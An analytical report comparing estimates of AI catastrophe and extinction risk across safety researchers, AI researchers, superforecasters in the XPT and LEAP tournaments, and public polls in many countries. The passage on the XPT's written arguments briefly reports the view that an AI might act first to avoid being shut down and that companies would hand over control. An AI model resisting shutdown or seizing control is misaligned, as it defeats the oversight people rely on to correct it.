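| Safety researchers | May 2021 | Drastic loss of future value because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 44 | 30% | 2020 safety survey, loosely |
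| AI researchers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | Biggest worry about AI, in their own words | 3,718 | None; 3.4% named existential risk | None |

Safety leaders gave a mean estimate of 34.1%, about 20 points higher than AI researchers' 14.4%. The comparison is rough because the leaders' question covered more causes, which should raise their estimates, but a slightly shorter period, which should lower them. If both groups were random samples, the margin of error would be about six points. They weren't, and AI progressed for more than two years between the surveys, but only a large bias would erase a difference of that size.

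### Do employers change estimates, or do people choose employers?

People at safety organisations may give high estimates because spending years on the arguments has made them more worried, because people who were already worried apply for those jobs, or both.

Sorting of this kind can produce a large gap without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 researchers, 600 put the risk at 2%, 250 at 10% and 150 at 40%. If 1% of the least worried group, 4% of the middle group and 20% of the most worried group take jobs in AI safety, safety organisations employ 46 of them. Their median estimate is 40%, because 30 of the 46 give that figure, while the median among the other 954 is 2%. Comparing the medians would exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of employer, since 120 of the 150 most worried researchers still work outside AI safety.

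The broad pattern in the surveys fits the idea that people sort themselves into institutions partly by their views on AI. People choose between universities and industry for many reasons, including pay, location and academic freedom, so there is little reason to expect a large difference in p(doom) between these sectors, and ESPAI did not find one. Few people would join an organisation devoted to preventing AI catastrophe if they thought the risk negligible. Frontier companies probably fall somewhere in between. Some of the company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said "deep believers" in advanced AI often leave academia to join frontier companies.

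There is also evidence that workplaces influence people's views. One interviewee said that people inside a frontier company watch AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another, so they find the next sceptical argument less convincing. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and punishes speculation. That culture may affect what they say in public more than what they believe, since academic respondents to ESPAI's anonymised survey gave the same median as those in industry. The influence of the arguments themselves is harder to isolate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found a link between familiarity with AI safety and concern, but people who are already worried have more reason to learn about the subject.

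ESPAI has the same problem. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median extinction estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues warn that people might think about the subject because they are concerned about it. They also report that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That figure looks like an error, because the paper elsewhere gives a median of 5% for the same outcome among people who had thought more.

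People also leave employers because of their beliefs. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He said that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understand the risks but are locked in a race (Fortune, 2026). If the most worried employees tend to resign, a company's average risk estimate will fall even though nobody who stays has become more optimistic. The 2021 safety survey also went to people who had recently left OpenAI, so it may have captured some views that a survey of current staff would miss.

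Coxon's comparison is one person's impression of two large companies. Public warnings like those described in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) are no better a guide to what the average employee thinks, because they come from people who chose to speak out. No survey discussed here gives a median estimate of extinction risk for the current staff of a frontier company.

Separating sorting from influence would require surveying the same people more than once. If new recruits to safety organisations already say 25% before their first day, influence at work can't explain their high estimates. If they start at 5% and reach 25% after two years, while similar researchers who stayed elsewhere don't change, the workplace is the more likely cause. LEAP already surveys the same experts repeatedly, so its organisers could record when a panel member changes jobs. Job changes might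 be too rare in a panel of 339 to give a clear answer. A safety organisation could get one sooner by surveying all its applicants when they apply and again a year later, including those it turned down.

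## Forecasting tournaments: subject experts, superforecasters and the public

University and industry researchers may give similar estimates of AI risk, but AI experts and superforecasters do not. In the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, these two groups debated for months, partly to test whether they could persuade each other, and they mostly could not. LEAP has since found that the two groups have similar near-term expectations for AI, so they seem to disagree mainly about the worst outcomes.

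### How the XPT worked

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock began planning the XPT in 2021. Tetlock's earlier tournaments had identified the first superforecasters. Karger recalled in an interview that many people were citing the estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He and Tetlock couldn't find any systematic attempt to ask a large group for such estimates.

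The tournament had 169 participants. The superforecasters had earned that name by predicting events such as foreign elections and changes in the price of gold over a year or two. The experts studied or worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or other dangers. Two analysts sorted applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, so the tournament's figures for AI experts come from a small group.

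Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the organisers' full report that a reader quoted in a comment on their summary of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the best ways of improving the world, and many of its members worry about AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce those risks. Their absence would have made the two groups look more alike than they are.

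The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams that mixed experts from all the fields. They discussed their reasons in writing and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined the two kinds of team, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
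4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could change their own one last time.

All participants estimated the chance that AI and several other dangers would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction included any fall in population to below 5,000. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects like the cost of training the largest AI system.

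The organisers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. Accuracy was harder to reward because the outcomes of some forecasts won't be known until 2100. For dates after 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more the closer they get.

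Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about questions whose answers nobody can check, but it rewards predicting other forecasters' answers, and people who do that well may not be good at predicting the future. Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, reports a median extinction estimate of 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts (only five people), compared with 3% among all AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years.

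### What four months of debate changed

The table gives median estimates of AI risk by 2100. The first row comes from the private forecasts in stage one, and the other rows come from the end of the tournament.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction, first forecast | 6% | 0.5% | 5.5 | 13 |
| AI causes extinction, final forecast | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |
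| AI causes a catastrophe, final forecast | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 6 |

(The XPT figures of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, which are also widely quoted, are for extinction from any cause.)

Debate roughly halved the gap in percentage points and reduced the ratio of odds by about a third. Nearly all the movement came from the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the narrowing is statistically significant by a conventional test if the forecasts are treated as independent. The forecasts weren't independent, because participants had spent months reading one another's arguments, and Karger puts little weight on the result. News about AI during those months could also have changed their forecasts.

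Dropout could also have lowered the expert median without anyone changing their mind, if the experts who left were more worried than those who stayed. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

Some of the exchanges were unproductive. In one that Karger described, an expert cited Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them for decades. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. A longer debate might not have helped much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results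 from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one side predicted a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and the other predicted 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the two sides converged very little, although participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject.

Experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical estimates, around 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes like asteroids, for which there are long historical records. This is evidence against explaining the gap on AI by a general tendency among experts to exaggerate the dangers they study. On nuclear war, the two groups disagreed by almost as large a factor as on AI, with nuclear experts giving 0.5% and superforecasters 0.07%. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so the disagreement seems to be more about how fragile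 civilisation is than about AI itself.

Timelines explain only a little of the gap between experts and superforecasters. Experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060, a small difference when the deadline for extinction is 2100. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two medians fell only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do, or what people would do about it.

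In their written arguments, sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and humanity would fight back. They also expected governments to regulate AI and companies to keep it away from critical systems. Worried participants replied that companies would hand over control because it would be more efficient, that an AI might act first to avoid being shut down, and that it might only need to succeed once. The groups also differed on economic growth. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

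The two groups were closer on how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers.

The organisers also questioned several hundred members of the public, who gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Their answers were far lower when the organisers presented the question differently. The 2% is not good evidence for a figure between those of the two expert groups.

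### Who was more accurate in the short run

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, puts the difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

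Despite this parity, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Three other questions were about AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

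On each question the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters', so each result is modest evidence in the experts' favour. The four results are not independent, because the same surge in language models produced them all. If they count as a single surprise, the odds are nearer 3 to 1 than the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying the four ratios together. The results also concern what AI can do, so a superforecaster could accept that AI was improving faster than expected and still think extinction very unlikely, as did those who were asked to assume artificial general intelligence.

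On climate technology, however, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts had predicted faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Although the AI and climate experts were different people, the climate results are a reason not to conclude from the AI questions that experts are better forecasters in general.

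The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run estimates to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, however, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend, so even the best records in the tournament are fairly weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about 2100.

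A second set of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the experts will again look better on capabilities, but that won't show whether they were right about the danger.

### Forecasters with short and long timelines

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, found a similar lack of connection in a review of forecasts for 2025. Most of the 421 forecasters came through the social network X and a newsletter on AI, and they were unusually worried. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, while 38% of AI researchers in ESPAI gave 10% or more.

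Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly good. They predicted that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. But they expected 62% on a cybersecurity test where AI reached 82%. They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion, and overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when it was about 0.6%.

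Epoch AI then compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group averaged -0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second averaged 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about -6 to 2. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

This doesn't show that timelines are irrelevant to accuracy, because the second group's timelines were not very long. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. Few of them had timelines as long as a typical ESPAI respondent's, let alone expected no HLMI this century. The comparison also grouped people by timeline rather than by risk estimate, and someone who expects HLMI soon may still think the risk is low.

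### LEAP's panel

LEAP tries to avoid some of the XPT's problems by asking a larger panel a few questions every month. Murphy and colleagues describe its 339 experts as 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

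Experts receive up to $2,000 a year for taking part, and LEAP rewards accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough. It uses proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. One well-known rule gives a forecaster who says *p* a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16 if they say 20%, and 0.25 if they say 50%.

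People connected with effective altruism were again more willing to take part, making up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded to the first survey. When LEAP gave their answers less weight to correct for this, the overall results did not change meaningfully. That is reassuring, although weighting can't correct for differences between people with the same affiliation.

LEAP also provides some of the best available evidence on whether forecasts differ by institution. In its first three surveys, differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. Individual experts disagreed a great deal, so profession was a poor guide to a person's forecast. About half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

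Those surveys mostly covered AI's progress and use, so the result may not apply to forecasts of catastrophe. It is also weak evidence about frontier companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia, and employees of leading AI companies were less likely than other invited experts to respond. The leaders of these companies expected much faster progress than the panel did. Several predicted human-level AI or better by 2029, while the average expert in 2025 gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, which is the closest to those predictions.

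Experts and superforecasters have mostly agreed in LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that when they differ, experts tend to expect more progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026. A larger difference appears in a pilot study cited in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, where AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% to a sharp acceleration of AI progress and superforecasters gave 8%.

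### LEAP's forecasts of harm

The ninth LEAP survey, in May and June 2026, covered harms of very different sizes. The smallest was an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

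Here the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, and the public was much more optimistic than either. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies an overall chance of roughly one in three by that date. The causes they most often expected were a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

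The same survey included a question about an AI catastrophe on the XPT's scale. Respondents answered once for a world of slow progress, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and once for a world of rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The published summary gives these medians for the experts.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
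|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the estimate is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said this was because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would go on to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

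Neither column is the experts' overall estimate, which also depends on how likely they think each scenario is. In 2025 the average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, leaving 49% for a moderate scenario in between. If *m* is the risk by 2100 in the moderate scenario, then

**overall risk = 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × *m* + 0.23 × 10%**

Since *m* should lie between 2% and 10%, the overall figure is about 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because it combines averages with medians and uses scenario probabilities from before the panel raised its expectations. It falls between the XPT's 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. It is unsurprisingly lower than the figure from the XPT's AI experts, since more than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists.

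The XPT and LEAP results suggest that superforecasters and experts disagree more as the harm gets worse. In LEAP, superforecasters were at least as confident as experts that AI will cause a deadly or very expensive accident. In the XPT, the experts' estimates were about six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and eight times for extinction. The two tournaments had different experts and took place almost four years apart, so part of this pattern could come from differences between the panels or changes in AI. The simplest test would be to compare the two groups' medians on LEAP's catastrophe question.

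The survey also covered harms that don't directly kill people. The median expert expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Forecasters also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Those who gave higher figures argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

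Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on first release because Anthropic had already released the models. Without such strict criteria, forecasters could keep arguing about who was right.

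### Where the forecasters live

Neither the XPT results described here nor Epoch AI's review separates participants by country. A gap between experts and superforecasters might partly reflect nationality if one group were more American than the other, but these results can't be used to check that.

In LEAP's first survey, 67% of the experts who responded lived in North America. In the original invitation pool, 60% lived in North America, 23% in Europe, 14% in Asia and 3% elsewhere, and Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to match these shares. The pool's regional mix reflects how they looked for experts. They invited staff of leading AI companies, including the Chinese firms Alibaba and DeepSeek, but also drew on an American panel of economists and, later, on speakers at economics events held in the United States or online. Weighting the answers to match this pool therefore doesn't make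 them representative of AI experts worldwide.

LEAP could compare continents only crudely. If its 339 experts matched the invitation pool, 47 would live in Asia and 203 in North America. With answers as widely spread as those to ESPAI's extinction question, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' means would be about seven percentage points, which is larger than the five-point gap between ESPAI's regional medians. Asking the same people more questions would show whether one continent's experts are consistently more worried, but LEAP would need to recruit more experts in Asia to represent the continent better.

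The public sample is more limited, because LEAP weights it to match the US population. The 35% chance of a major AI accident is therefore an American estimate, and LEAP doesn't show whether people in India or Germany would give a much lower or higher one.

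## Public opinion across countries

LEAP's public sample is American, but pollsters have asked people in more than a hundred other countries what they think of AI. Answers differ more by region in these polls than in the surveys of AI researchers. People in East Asia are among the least worried and Americans among the most. The main international polls cover feelings and expectations, but none includes a question about how likely a catastrophe is.

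### Concern, expected benefit and probability

Concern, stated probability, and expected net benefit are different things. People can expect AI to do more good than harm and still worry about the harm.

The results of American polls from 2026 depend heavily on what the pollster asked. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Quinnipiac, in a poll covered in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's own lives. YouGov (2026) asked about AI's effects on society, and Gallup (2026) asked about the number of jobs in ten years. Only LEAP asked for the probability of a defined event.

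| Question to Americans in 2026 | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | Concern | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited |
| Effect on their own daily lives (Quinnipiac) | Net benefit | 55% expect more harm than good |
| Effect on society (YouGov) | Net benefit | 47% negative, 16% positive |
| Number of US jobs in ten years (Gallup) | Prediction of one effect | 79% expect fewer |
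| AI accident with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (LEAP) | Probability | Median of 35% |

The first four results are shares of people, while the last is a typical person's probability, so one can't be converted into the other. If every American thought there was a 51% chance that AI would do more harm than good, 100% of them might tell Quinnipiac that they expected more harm, even though they were all nearly undecided.

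The Gallup and Pew results also suggest that many people who expect AI to cause some harm are not mainly concerned about the technology. If both samples represent the country, at least 27% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but are not more concerned than excited about it.

### Whom the international polls ask

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew report on 25 countries, provides the best recent comparison of concern about AI. Respondents said whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were mainly concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy, with a median of 34%. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face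 in ten and through a mixed-mode panel in Australia. The American figures on concern come from a survey of 5,023 adults in June.

The research company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, on average, 52% were excited about products and services that use AI and 53% were nervous about them. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so the same person can report both. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents in China agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos interviews people mostly online, and in many poorer countries its respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population.

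The World Risk Poll reaches many more people without internet access. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) describes results from 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Gallup's interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% said it would mostly help and 28% said mostly harm, while 30% had no opinion or didn't know. South Koreans were among the most hopeful, with 70% expecting mostly help, and Tanzanians were among the least, with 62% expecting mostly harm.

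Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists the poll's AI question for 2021 but not for 2023 or 2025. The 2025 wave reached 143,459 people in 140 countries and territories, according to the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), so including the question would have given researchers a worldwide measurement from after the launch of ChatGPT. If the question returns, Chinese results will be hard to compare with those from 2021, because Gallup has since switched to surveying volunteers from online panels in China.

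Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 48,000 people online in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 for a fourth study, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Trust is a poor substitute for a risk estimate, since people can trust a chatbot's answers and still fear what later systems might do.

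Some polls also compare concern about AI with other worries. The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and found that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). But AI can rise in such a ranking because people have become less worried about something else.

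### Where people are most and least worried

In Pew's survey, the share of people who were mainly concerned averaged 24% in the four Asian countries (India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea), 28% in the three sub-Saharan African countries, 37% in the ten European countries, 41% in the three Latin American countries, and 48% in the United States and Canada. These averages count each country equally. Like the Asian and African averages, the shares in Israel and Turkey were well below the median. Israel and South Korea were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

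Ipsos also finds a regional divide, but its results for Latin America are more positive than Pew's. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely than average to be excited about AI products and to see more benefits than drawbacks. In Pew's survey, 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited. Some of this difference probably comes from the samples, because Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face while Ipsos relies heavily on people who are online. The questions also differ, and a Brazilian who likes AI products might still be uneasy about the spread of AI through daily life.

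Differences within a continent can be as large as those between continents. In Europe, concern ranged from 29% in Germany to 50% in Italy. The World Risk Poll found even more variation within Asia:

| Part of Asia, 2021 | Mostly help | Mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 57% | 13% |
| Southeastern | 33% | 27% |
| Central | 33% | 28% |
| Southern | 31% | 36% |

Eastern Asia was much closer to Northern and Western Europe (48% and 27%) than to Southern Asia. A claim that "Asians" are optimistic about AI therefore fits Japan, South Korea and China much better than the rest of the continent.

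Southeast Asia's reputation for optimism about AI depends partly on which questions people are asked. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) calls the region's countries among the world's most optimistic about AI and reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. People who are pessimistic about AI could also expect such change. In Pew's survey, Indonesians were close to the international median, with 32% mainly concerned and 14% mainly excited. IfM Engage's *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* describes the region's outlook as cautious.

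India's low level of concern also needs to be interpreted with care. Only 19% of Indians told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI, but 26% gave no answer. Excluding them raises the concerned share to 26%, which is still low but well above South Korea's 16%. At least 28% of Indians also gave a view without reporting any prior knowledge of AI, since 74% gave a view but only 46% had heard or read even a little about it. In Kenya, that figure was at least 43%.

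Comparing countries in both Pew's survey and the World Risk Poll gives a rough check on whether the national differences last.

| Country | Mostly help, 2021 | Mostly harm, 2021 | More concerned, 2025 | Equally both, 2025 | More excited, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70% | 15% | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| Japan | 62% | 13% | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Germany | 59% | 20% | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Sweden | 58% | 14% | 31% | 45% | 22% |
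| United States | 32% | 34% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Kenya | 25% or less | 57% | 31% | 43% | 17% |

The first five countries rank in the same order on hope in 2021 and on lack of concern in 2025. This is good evidence that the difference between Americans and South Koreans is real, because it appears in separate samples, four years apart, with different questions. Most South Koreans chose "mostly help" in the World Risk Poll, which had no balanced option, and this suggests that many of the 61% who later chose "equally" lean towards optimism. Some of the 61% may also have chosen "equally" because they prefer the middle of a scale, a preference that is more common in some cultures than others.

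Kenya is an exception, as it was among the most pessimistic countries in 2021 but slightly below Pew's median for concern in 2025. Kenyans may have become more hopeful as they began to use AI products. The difference may also come from the wording of the questions, since "machines or robots" that make their own decisions may have sounded more alarming than AI in daily life. The two polls are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

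### Americans after the warnings of September 2026

Two polls found high levels of concern about AI soon after former employees and other insiders gave prominent warnings about it in September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The second poll came from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. It found that 64% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

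Concern was already high before the warnings, so these results don't show that the warnings made Americans more worried. The share of Americans who told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, three months before the warnings. The last rise is small enough to be chance. Pew would have to ask its June question again to measure the effect of the warnings.

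In most of the countries Pew surveyed in 2025, people over 50 were more likely than people under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap was 41 points in Greece but only seven in the United States, where concern may be changing more among some groups than in the population as a whole. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that by June 2026 young Americans were becoming more worried and less excited. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 about the speed of development. Because the usual age difference may have reversed in the United States, a country's age structure is unlikely to predict its level of concern reliably.

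### The American public and AI experts

The clearest comparison between people in different positions comes from within the United States. Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in the second half of 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them.

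Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. This 36-point gap is slightly larger than the one between the most and least concerned of the 25 countries Pew surveyed. The experts were also more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (56%, compared with 17% of the public).

Because everyone lived in the same country and answered the same questions, neither translation nor national circumstances can explain the gap. It may still reflect who becomes an AI expert. AI experts are disproportionately highly educated men, and in many of the countries Pew surveyed in 2025, women and people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. The experts also chose to work in AI and may profit from it. Comparing them with members of the public of the same sex, age and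 education would show how much of the gap remains.

The result also shows that general optimism about AI is a poor guide to estimates of extinction risk. Pew's AI experts were far more excited about the technology than the public was, yet AI researchers in ESPAI gave extinction a median chance of 5%. Pew's sample was American and ESPAI's was international, but both consisted largely of people who publish or present AI research.

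### What might explain national differences

The relationship between income and concern about AI differs between polls. In the World Risk Poll, people in the poorest regions were the most likely to expect harm, but in Pew's survey, Kenya, Nigeria and India were all below the median for concern. Concern also varies widely among wealthy countries. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States have heard a lot about AI, yet the share who are mainly concerned ranges from 28% in Japan to 50% in the United States.

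Income has a much clearer relationship with awareness of AI. Poushter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between a country's output per person and the share of people who have heard a lot about AI. But the correlation between that share and the share who are mainly concerned is only about 0.36, which could be due to chance in a sample of 25 countries. Within many countries, the relationship is reversed. In South Korea, for example, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Comparing countries therefore doesn't show that learning about AI makes people more worried.

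Trust in government predicts concern about AI better. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between trusting one's own country to regulate AI and being mainly concerned is about -0.5. Without India, where 89% trust their country to regulate AI, it is about -0.4. Greece is at the other extreme, with 22% trusting their country and 47% mainly concerned. Japan and Australia are clear exceptions. Only 41% of Japanese people trust Japan to regulate AI, yet few are mainly concerned, while Australians have both high trust (65%) and high concern (49%).

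Trust in regulators might reduce concern about AI, but people who like AI may also be more relaxed about who regulates it. Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 countries, people who were excited about AI were more trusting of their own government to regulate it, and often of the United States, the European Union and China too. This seems partly to reflect a general tendency to be positive.

American polls suggest that opinion also depends on which party is in government. In late 2024, under a Democratic president, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). By October 2026, under a Republican president, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The polls asked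 different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but national income and culture can't explain such a quick change. A poll taken after a change of government might rank countries differently.

AI use seems more closely related to expected benefit than to worry. In the YouGov poll, 62% of people who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves expected negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all Americans. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. The YouGov difference doesn't show that using AI makes people hopeful, because people who dislike AI have less reason to use it.

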